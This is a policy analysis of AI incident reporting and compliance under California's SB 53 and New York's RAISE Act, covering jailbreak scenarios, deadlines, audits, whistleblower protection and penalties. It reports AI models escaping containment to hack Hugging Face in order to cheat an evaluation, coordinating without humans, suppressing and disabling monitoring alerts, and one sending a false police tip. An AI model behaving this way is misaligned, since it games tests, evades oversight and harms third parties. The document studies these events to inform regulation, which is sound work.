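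**People direct a largely automated espionage campaign.** Anthropic reported such a campaign in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Whether a similar campaign would be reportable now would depend on how much the people did. If they picked the targets and approved the important steps, their oversight was probably meaningful even if the model did most of the work. If they only started the campaign and collected the results, it may not have been. The damage is also hard to measure. Both laws count loss of intangible property, but a victim still has the files that a spy copied, so someone would have to put a price on the lost secrecy and show that it exceeded $1 billion.

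Suppose a jailbroken model gives a group expert help with making a nerve agent, and police arrest them the day before they plan to use it. The risk was catastrophic but did not materialise, so the developer would not have to report it under either reading. If one of the plotters had poisoned himself while making the agent, the incident might be reportable under the broader reading.

**An attack injures 60 people.** The developer must report it if the weapon was chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, the model's expert-level help materially contributed, and more than 50 of the injuries were serious. If only 20 were serious, the developer must report it on the broader reading but not on the strict one. If the weapon was an ordinary bomb, the developer doesn't have to report it on either reading.

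### The broader definition New York first passed

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 would have covered more of these cases. It required large developers to report "safety incidents", which included any known case of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). It also listed four kinds of event that counted without any harm, as long as they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

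- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
- theft, leak, malicious use or escape of a model's weights
- critical failure of any technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

A universal jailbreak for biological weapons looks like a critical failure of a technical control, and anyone who uses it in breach of the developer's terms is probably making unauthorised use of the model. The evidence condition would have excluded most minor jailbreaks, such as one that produces a single rude or mildly dangerous answer.

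That condition would also have caused arguments. OpenAI already says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for its models. A developer could have claimed that finding another one only confirmed a known risk and was not evidence of an *increased* risk. The state could have replied that a working method is much more dangerous than a suspicion that one exists.

| Case | Current laws, strict reading | Current laws, broader reading | RAISE Act as first passed |
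|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons | No | No | Probably |
| People use a jailbroken model in a $40 million ransomware attack | No | No | Unclear, because critical harm from crime also required no meaningful human intervention |
| People direct a largely automated espionage campaign | No, unless damage exceeds $1 billion and oversight was not meaningful | Possibly, if oversight was not meaningful | Possibly |
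| Police stop a nerve agent plot | No | No | Probably |
| Chemical attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | Probably, as evidence of increased risk, although fewer than 100 people were hurt |

New York replaced this definition in March 2026, before any developer had to report under it.

### The reporting deadlines

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to DIGIT. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

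The second trigger stops a company from gaining time by delaying its formal decision. Suppose an attacker uses Quillon's chatbot to make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people. On 5 May 2027, Quillon's engineers find the conversations and confirm that the model corrected the attacker's mistakes. On 20 May, the company's safety committee formally classes the attack as a critical safety incident.

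In New York, the 72 hours probably start on 5 May, so the report is due on 8 May. In California, Quillon could argue that it did not discover the incident until the committee decided, which would move its deadline from 20 May to 4 June. A court might not accept this argument, but California's text doesn't rule it out as clearly as New York's does.

Both states also require developers to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. This deadline would apply if Quillon's attacker were still free and had more of the chemical.

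The 24-hour rule is narrower than it seems because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. If Quillon notices that a user with a jailbroken model is about to release a nerve agent, neither law requires it to call the police, because nobody has been harmed yet. Quillon would surely call them anyway, and other laws may require it to. But the rule mostly helps after a first attack, even though it could be most useful in preventing one.

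None of these deadlines limits how long a company can take to notice an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference.

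### What a report contains and who can read it

An incident report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer does not have to explain how a jailbreak worked or whether it has fixed the problem. It may amend the report if it learns more.

Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where they and developers can submit reports confidentially. The researcher with the universal jailbreak could use it, but a report must explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and the researcher would struggle to do that. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but both it and DIGIT can choose whether to review reports from the public.

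Neither state lets the public obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, but both let officials share them within government. California's Attorney General and Cal OES may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's DIGIT may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who can sue the developer. DIGIT may consider the same risks but doesn't have to.

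Neither law requires the state to warn other developers. This matters for jailbreaks because a method that works on one company's model may also work on another's.

The public will get annual summaries at most. Cal OES must report combined, anonymous information to the Legislature and the governor each year from 1 January 2027, according to *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. DIGIT's annual reports start a year later. If developers have to report only disasters and deception by models, these summaries may contain very little about jailbreaks.

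### The Hugging Face hack as a test of the threshold

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face showed how high the threshold is. It was a containment failure during OpenAI's own tests and involved no jailbreak or malicious user.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the two models involved broke in through a security flaw, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later said at a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, without humans.

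OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The hack matched much of the definition, since it was a cyberattack by models that had evaded their developer's control, apparently without meaningful human oversight. But nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the parts of the definition about weights and loss of control, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The break-in did cause some harm, so the officials' conclusion is easier to explain on the strict reading of "harm".

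The best argument for reporting would have relied on deception, since that part of the definition requires no harm. The models were trying to cheat on OpenAI's evaluation and had communicated in ways that OpenAI did not intend. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking, so it probably wasn't "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI. But escaping a test environment does not necessarily deceive the people who run it, and the state would also have had to show materially increased catastrophic risk.

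The original New York text would have made the question much simpler, because it listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. A successful attack on another company was fairly strong evidence that such behaviour could lead to something worse.

OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, involving RubyGems, and suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the EU's reporting duty is unclear.

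### Proposals to widen the definition

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

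The word "could" means the proposal would cover some near misses, and a duty to monitor would address companies' delays in noticing incidents. But the proposal concerns what models do before release, so it would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face and leave the researcher's universal jailbreak unreported. It may also benefit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that smaller competitors may struggle to absorb the cost of such controls. OpenAI has described "great cost and delays" from its own tighter security.

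Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that the narrower law was a mistake and that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. His office announced the resulting report on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards set by the state, and state power to order a dangerous model's shutdown in an emergency.

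These are recommendations, and no amendment to the incident definition appears to have passed by December 2026. At a hearing on SB 53 in late October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills once the Legislature returned (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

The federal government is also building a reporting system. In October, a new White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force is looking at jailbreaks as well as breaches and hacks.

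The same month, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published more detailed voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, so a jailbreak is not a control incident.

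Federal definitions could eventually affect state reporting, because both states can let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's own if it is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still get a copy of each report. The October guidance would be a poor substitute, since its main definition would not cover a chemical attack by someone with a jailbroken model.

### Whether developers should report near misses

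*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. The researcher's jailbreak and the nerve agent plot both fit this definition.

The case for reporting near misses is that they happen much more often than disasters, so a regulator that waits for disasters will learn very slowly. Hoefer argues that collected reports can show which controls keep failing and which safeguards catch the failures. If Cal OES learned that the same jailbreak had worked on four companies' biological filters, it could warn other companies. GovAI's brief recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training and internal use, and having the most serious ones independently investigated.

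Companies' voluntary disclosures are not a reliable substitute. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI hack, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. They want independent reporting that also covers openly available models and AI agents. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier threshold.

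The most practical objection to treating every successful jailbreak as a reportable near miss is the volume of reports. In one Gray Swan contest, about 160,000 of 5.7 million attacks (2.8%) broke models' safeguards. Reporting each one would have overwhelmed Cal OES and DIGIT, which hired its first full-time employee only in September. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count how to sort incident information among California's important early decisions, but they also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

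Overload is mainly a reason to define near misses narrowly. A rule for jailbreaks might read:

> A frontier developer must report any universal jailbreak that gives expert-level help with a weapon listed in this act, if it works on a publicly available model with its normal safeguards running.

This would cover the researcher's discovery but very few of the 160,000 successes. The state would have to define "universal" and set the test questions itself. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting by choosing questions that its model can't answer even when jailbroken.

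Developers also have reason to worry about reporting their weaknesses to the state. A working jailbreak is useful to anyone who steals it, and each agency that receives a copy is another place it could be stolen from. The state could reduce this danger by asking for the subject area, the kind of method, the effort required and the date of the fix, while leaving the working prompts with the developer.

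Legal exposure is harder to deal with. As Hoefer notes, a candid report that explains what failed and when engineers knew about it would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies may therefore write reports that reveal as little as possible. GovAI suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. If the protection were too broad, though, a careless company could escape the consequences of bad safeguards by reporting promptly.

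A duty to report jailbreaks could also discourage companies from looking for them. A company that searched less thoroughly than OpenAI did before launching GPT-5.6 would probably find and report fewer. The rule above partly avoids this problem because it ignores jailbreaks that a developer fixes before release. For released models, the state could also require reports from outside testers, so that a developer could not avoid reports by refusing to search.

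## Checking whether a developer followed its own framework

A developer can violate its framework without causing an incident it must report. To detect the violation, someone has to compare what the company promised with what it did, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone to do that regularly. Outsiders can make part of the comparison from published documents, but most of the useful evidence stays inside the company.

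### How to check a framework

The work has four steps:

1. Extract each commitment from the version of the framework in force at the time. Anyone can do this, apart from redacted passages.
2. Decide what evidence would show that the developer kept the commitment. Anyone can do this too, ideally before reading the company's own account of its compliance.
3. Compare that evidence with the transparency report, the system card and whatever outside testers have published. This works only for commitments that leave public traces.
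4. Ask for what is missing. This needs access to the company, through its consent, a subpoena or an employee.

Extracting commitments takes care because many sentences in a framework commit the company to nothing. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, so it could consult nobody and still comply. It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which lets it argue that a tier was impracticable for a particular model. Sentences that only describe current practice, such as encrypting model weights, are probably binding, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework and makes no exception for passages in the present tense.

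Here is how the second step might look for some of OpenAI's commitments:

| What OpenAI commits to | Evidence that would settle it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Document the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model | The report | Anyone |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Both versions, and the date the change took effect | Anyone can compare versions; OpenAI knows when its practice changed |
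| Review the risk tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk | Dated notes of the review | OpenAI |
| Write down why that risk is acceptable and what could make the conclusion wrong | The document, dated before the release | OpenAI |
| Assess the whole framework at least every 12 months | The assessment, first due by 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
| Limit and monitor access to unreleased model weights | Access settings and logs | OpenAI |

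An outsider can fully check only the first of these. A system card may mention some of the others, but it would give only the company's claim that it held a review, and a checker would want the notes from that review.

Outsiders can find it hard to establish even simple facts about a company. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and named the executive its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry report to. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. An organisation chart and a few interviews would show whether the people who used to review biological risks still do.

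SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for test logs or meeting minutes. Someone checking compliance two years after a release might find that the developer has lawfully deleted the evidence.

### Who can check, and with what powers

| Checker | What it can see | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Review incident reports and share them with other officials | SB 53 doesn't give it the job of checking frameworks |
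| California Attorney General | Whatever a subpoena can obtain, and reports from employees | Sue the developer | Companies can resist, and investigations take time |
| DIGIT | Similar reports, and details of each large developer's ownership | Make rules and refer cases to New York's Attorney General | Very few staff; the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York Attorney General | Whatever a subpoena can obtain | Sue the developer | Cannot enforce the act before 2027 |
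| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company shows them | Publish findings, if their contract allows it | The company can end their access |
| Employees | What happens day to day | Report it | The law protects only some of them |
| Watchdog groups | Public documents | Publicise a gap and complain to officials | Cannot demand records or sue under either act |
| Illinois auditors | Company records, from 2028 | Report each year on compliance | Illinois only |

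Under SB 53, Cal OES mainly receives and reviews reports. The law doesn't let it enter a company, question its staff or demand its test logs, although "trust but verify" relies on public bodies to check what companies claim. In their report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues urge California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Several employers compete for the relevant experts, as the report's list of contributors shows. Since working on it, one has joined Cal OES, one Anthropic and another OpenAI.

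California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has more power because he can subpoena records. His investigation of the Hugging Face hack suggests what subpoenas can obtain. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. But his office learned from OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI disputes that it was obstructive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had engaged "constructively" with the office and would continue to do so.

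The case also raises doubts about the records themselves. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. An investigator who obtains every log still has to ask whether the logs recorded everything.

New York's DIGIT will have two advantages over Cal OES. Large developers must pay for its work, and it can make rules. It could, for example, require each developer to routinely file a list of its commitments with evidence for each one, similar to the table of OpenAI's promises above. But DIGIT has very few staff to review the filings.

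Outside evaluators can see more than a watchdog group can, and they often understand what they see better than government officials do. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI brought in METR, the nonprofit that compares companies' safety policies, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But evaluators need an invitation from the developer and employees who are willing to talk. Neither state requires a developer to give evaluators access unless it has committed to doing so in its framework.

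Of the three states, only Illinois will require yearly outside audits, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check the four commitments in the table for which only OpenAI has the evidence. Some companies have also promised audits voluntarily, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

### The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI

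The most specific public allegations so far that a developer broke its framework have come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies but has no legal powers. In February 2026 and again in September, it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Both complaints concern safeguards against a model acting on its own rather than against jailbreaks, but anyone checking compliance would treat a broken promise about jailbreaks the same way.

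OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

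OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its intention in the system card published with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

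The dispute therefore depended on what the sentence meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy. Anyone with the framework can form a view on the sentence's meaning. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and used tests of related abilities as proxies.

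OpenAI's position has a weakness whichever reading of the sentence is correct, because the company explained its narrower reading in a document released with the model when it could have amended the framework beforehand. If developers can settle the meaning of a promise on the day they rely on it, outsiders can't know in advance what the promise requires. Even an honest misreading would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, since SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements and not to the duty to follow the framework.

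The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty appears to have followed by December 2026.

**GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI published a new framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May, and the Midas Project was working from it by September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the group's allegation that OpenAI had since broken the law with at least three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The new framework has four categories of risk: hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for any of the three releases.

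OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and described the newer document as explaining how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

Forlini's article describes the commitment as a promise to give every new model a tier from one to three in each category. The framework is looser. OpenAI limits the use of tiers to cases where they are appropriate and practicable, calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and sets out no tiers for manipulation. These limits weaken a complaint that rests only on missing numbers.

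The complaint is stronger if it concerns missing assessments. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, weapons and loss of control, and that it documents the results in its model reports. SB 53 requires those reports to include at least a summary. OpenAI has a reasonable answer for hacking, because it rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the older Preparedness Framework, and a reader can work out roughly which tier that corresponds to. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, so a reader has no rating to convert into a tier.

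OpenAI published some relevant evidence in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, where it reports that the model is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including getting around controls. But this comparison doesn't show whether Astra can reliably evade detection, which is part of OpenAI's second loss-of-control tier.

The next step would be to ask OpenAI for its loss-of-control assessment of each model and the date of each assessment. If OpenAI finished the assessments before the releases, at most it failed to publish them. If it never made them, it probably skipped part of its own process, which would be much more serious. Only OpenAI, or someone who can compel it to answer, can say which is true. No official body appears to have published a finding on the complaint by December.

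Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. He is right, and that should make breaches easier to avoid, but it doesn't make them easier to prove. In both cases, the Midas Project got as far as it could with public documents, but OpenAI held the decisive evidence internally.

### Which employees the law protects

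Employees can supply this kind of evidence, and SB 53 protects some of them. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from making certain reports, and may not retaliate against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

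In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, counts SB 53, which bans restrictive contracts, among the bills the case influenced.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. An employee who successfully sues over a violation can recover attorney's fees. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

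But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That almost certainly includes someone who tests biological safeguards, but probably not an engineer who keeps the servers running, a lawyer who reviews the system card or a salesperson who hears a customer describe a jailbreak. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often hire outside firms to attack their models.

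The law protects only disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out journalists, watchdog groups, outside evaluators and, surprisingly, Cal OES, the agency that receives incident reports.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" goes too far, because California already had a general whistleblower law protecting employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law to the government. SB 53 adds the most protection for safety staff who see a serious danger that breaks no law.

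Suppose a server engineer at Quillon discovers that someone turned off the filter on the model's biology answers. If Quillon promised in its framework to keep the filter running, she can report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the Attorney General, and the general law should protect her. If Quillon promised only "appropriate" safeguards, she may have seen a danger but no clear violation. SB 53's special protection would cover a safety researcher who reported that danger, but probably not the engineer. A vague framework therefore makes it riskier for most of a company's staff to report dangers.

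The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general labour law fills much of the gap, and it covers more people than SB 53 does. It protects employees in any job, former employees and individual contractors if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published their account and OpenAI responded.

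OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or name the policies.

The researchers accuse the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers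 wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that invites an evaluator in still has secrets to protect, and an employee assigned to talk to that evaluator could share more than the company's policies allow. OpenAI may also have enforced its policies more strictly because the conversations were embarrassing. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is closer to the truth without the investigation's findings, the messages to METR and the policies.

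SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if their account is entirely right. As safety researchers, they may well have been covered employees, but SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR. They would have a better case if they had first raised a catastrophic risk or a violation with a manager and OpenAI had dismissed them for that. The public accounts don't establish that they raised either with a manager.

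Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could make outside evaluation harder. An evaluator needs employees to explain which logs exist, which tests failed and what a document leaves out. If employees believe they could lose their jobs for saying too much, they will say less or refer questions to a lawyer. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation begins, what staff may share. California could reduce it further by protecting employees who share information in good faith with an evaluator the developer has engaged.

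### Following the procedure and having a safeguard that works

Suppose an auditor overcomes all these obstacles. Quillon has promised 60 hours of jailbreak testing by each of two outside teams, and a review by its safety committee. The auditor obtains the contracts, the teams' time sheets and the committee's minutes. One team worked 61 hours and the other 64, neither found a jailbreak, and the committee read both reports, so Quillon followed its framework.

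The auditor still doesn't know whether the safeguards work. Both teams may have been excellent and the model very hard to break. Or Quillon may have hired the cheapest firms it could find, and they may have spent their hours on old tricks from the internet that every major model now resists. The contracts, time sheets and minutes would look much the same in both cases. The auditor's report would be accurate even if an experienced attacker could break the model in 15 minutes.

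A breach also doesn't prove that the safeguards are weak. If one team had stopped testing early, the model might still have withstood every later attack. The breach would still matter, because nobody could have known at the time what the team would have found in the remaining hours.

Testing whether a safeguard works requires attacking it, which takes different skills from auditing records. The tester needs access to the model as customers receive it, with its filters running, and to each layer of safeguards separately. SecureBio needed that kind of access to find the weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A compliance auditor's record that OpenAI had used an outside tester would not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

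Test results for a safeguard can also go out of date, unlike a record of what the company did. If Quillon's testers spent 60 hours trying to break the model in March 2027 and failed, somebody with a new technique may still succeed in April. An annual audit is therefore suited to checking what a company did, but a safeguard needs new tests whenever the model, its filters or the attackers' methods change.

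A developer can narrow the gap by promising a result instead of a procedure. If Quillon commits to keeping its model resistant to 60 hours of expert attack for as long as the model is on sale, an auditor can't confirm compliance from time sheets alone, so someone has to test the model again.

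## Penalties and lawsuits when a developer breaks its commitments

In California, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. From January 2027, New York's penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As of December 2026, California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over safety in November under older laws, which also let a court order a company to change its practices.

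### What the states can punish

The penalty section of SB 53, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces, covers a large developer that:

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the act
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act bans
- fails to follow its own framework

Under California's SB 53, the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. New York's RAISE Act penalizes the same failures and also fines developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement.

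In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. Neither act lets customers, competitors or people harmed by a jailbroken model sue a developer for violating its framework. In California, covered employees can sue if a developer violates their whistleblower rights.

SB 53's penalty section covers only large developers, although some of the law's duties also apply to smaller ones. If Quillon had hidden a critical safety incident in December 2026, when it was still below the revenue threshold, it would have broken SB 53, but California would have needed another law to punish it.

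The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the ban on misleading statements also covers a developer's claims about whether it follows its framework. The developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose Quillon announces that it knows of no universal jailbreak for biology, but a contractor reported one the day before. If the executive who made the announcement had read the report, she has no defence. If nobody had read the report yet, she acted in good faith, but a court would still ask whether it was reasonable to make the claim without checking, and a company with no system for passing on such reports might lose.

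Good faith does not excuse a failure to follow the framework, though it could make the violation less severe and reduce the penalty. A court would probably treat an evaluation that finished three days late, like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2024, much more leniently than a decision to skip testing.

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If Quillon promised to keep its biology filter running and turned it off for 90 days, the state could count one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or 90 daily violations, with a maximum of $90 million. The lower count is probably easier to defend, because California's legislators did not write a daily penalty into the law.

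The state would have a stronger case for adding up penalties for different failures. If Quillon skipped its outside testing, left the required summary out of its transparency report and then told the public that it had followed its framework, it would risk $3 million in penalties in California, and $7 million in New York if a court counted the second and third failures as later violations.

### What a $1 million penalty is worth to a large company

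A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day, or $1 million every 18 minutes. But delaying a new model doesn't stop all of the company's sales, because customers keep paying for older models. A fairer comparison uses only the extra revenue from the new model. The table is based on an assumed 5% increase in the company's revenue.

| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Time to earn $1 million | Revenue lost if the new model is a week late | Delay that costs $1 million |
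|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the threshold for a large developer | $1.4 million | 18 hours | $0.5 million | 15 days |
| $800 million, like Quillon | $2.2 million | 11 hours | $0.8 million | 9 days |
| $30 billion | $82 million | 18 minutes | $29 million | 6 hours |

Quillon's two outside teams each do 60 hours of jailbreak testing. If they work eight-hour days at the same time, the testing takes about ten days, including a weekend. That wait costs Quillon about $1.1 million in revenue, roughly the same as the maximum penalty for skipping the testing. The same wait costs the $30 billion company about $41 million, so it could skip the testing, pay the full penalty and still be $40 million ahead.

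A company would also consider its chance of getting caught. If it thinks the state has a one in ten chance of discovering and proving the violation, the expected penalty is $100,000. At those odds, the maximum penalty would have to be about $410 million to match the cost of a ten-day delay for the larger company.

SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of training. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, though only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's maximum is fixed, so it is most burdensome for the smallest companies the law covers.

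These figures are rough. Lost profit would be smaller than lost revenue, but a company could also permanently lose customers to a rival during a delay. A company can often legally avoid a ten-day wait by changing its framework.

### Court orders, internal records and reputation

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, could cost a large company far more than these penalties. If a court made the $30 billion company hold back its new model for 30 days, it would lose about $123 million in revenue on the same assumption. A court could also order a developer to turn a filter back on or give an outside tester access. SB 53's penalty section does not mention injunctions, so the Attorney General would have to seek one under other law.

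Lawsuits also expose internal records. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the state could obtain messages in which engineers warned that a safeguard was weak. Customers, investors and other states could then use any records made public in their own lawsuits. This gives executives a reason to take such warnings seriously, but it could also discourage staff from putting them in writing.

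Reputation matters most when customers notice what a developer does. A hospital that buys AI services may drop a supplier that lied about its safeguards, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may never hear about the lie.

### How older law makes published promises enforceable

A company could face legal action for false claims about its safeguards long before SB 53, because federal and state laws ban deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them.

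The FTC used this approach against the video-calling company Zoom in 2020. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent even the company from listening to calls, but the FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could have let it listen. No law required Zoom to offer that level of security. Zoom settled without a fine and agreed to set up a security programme.

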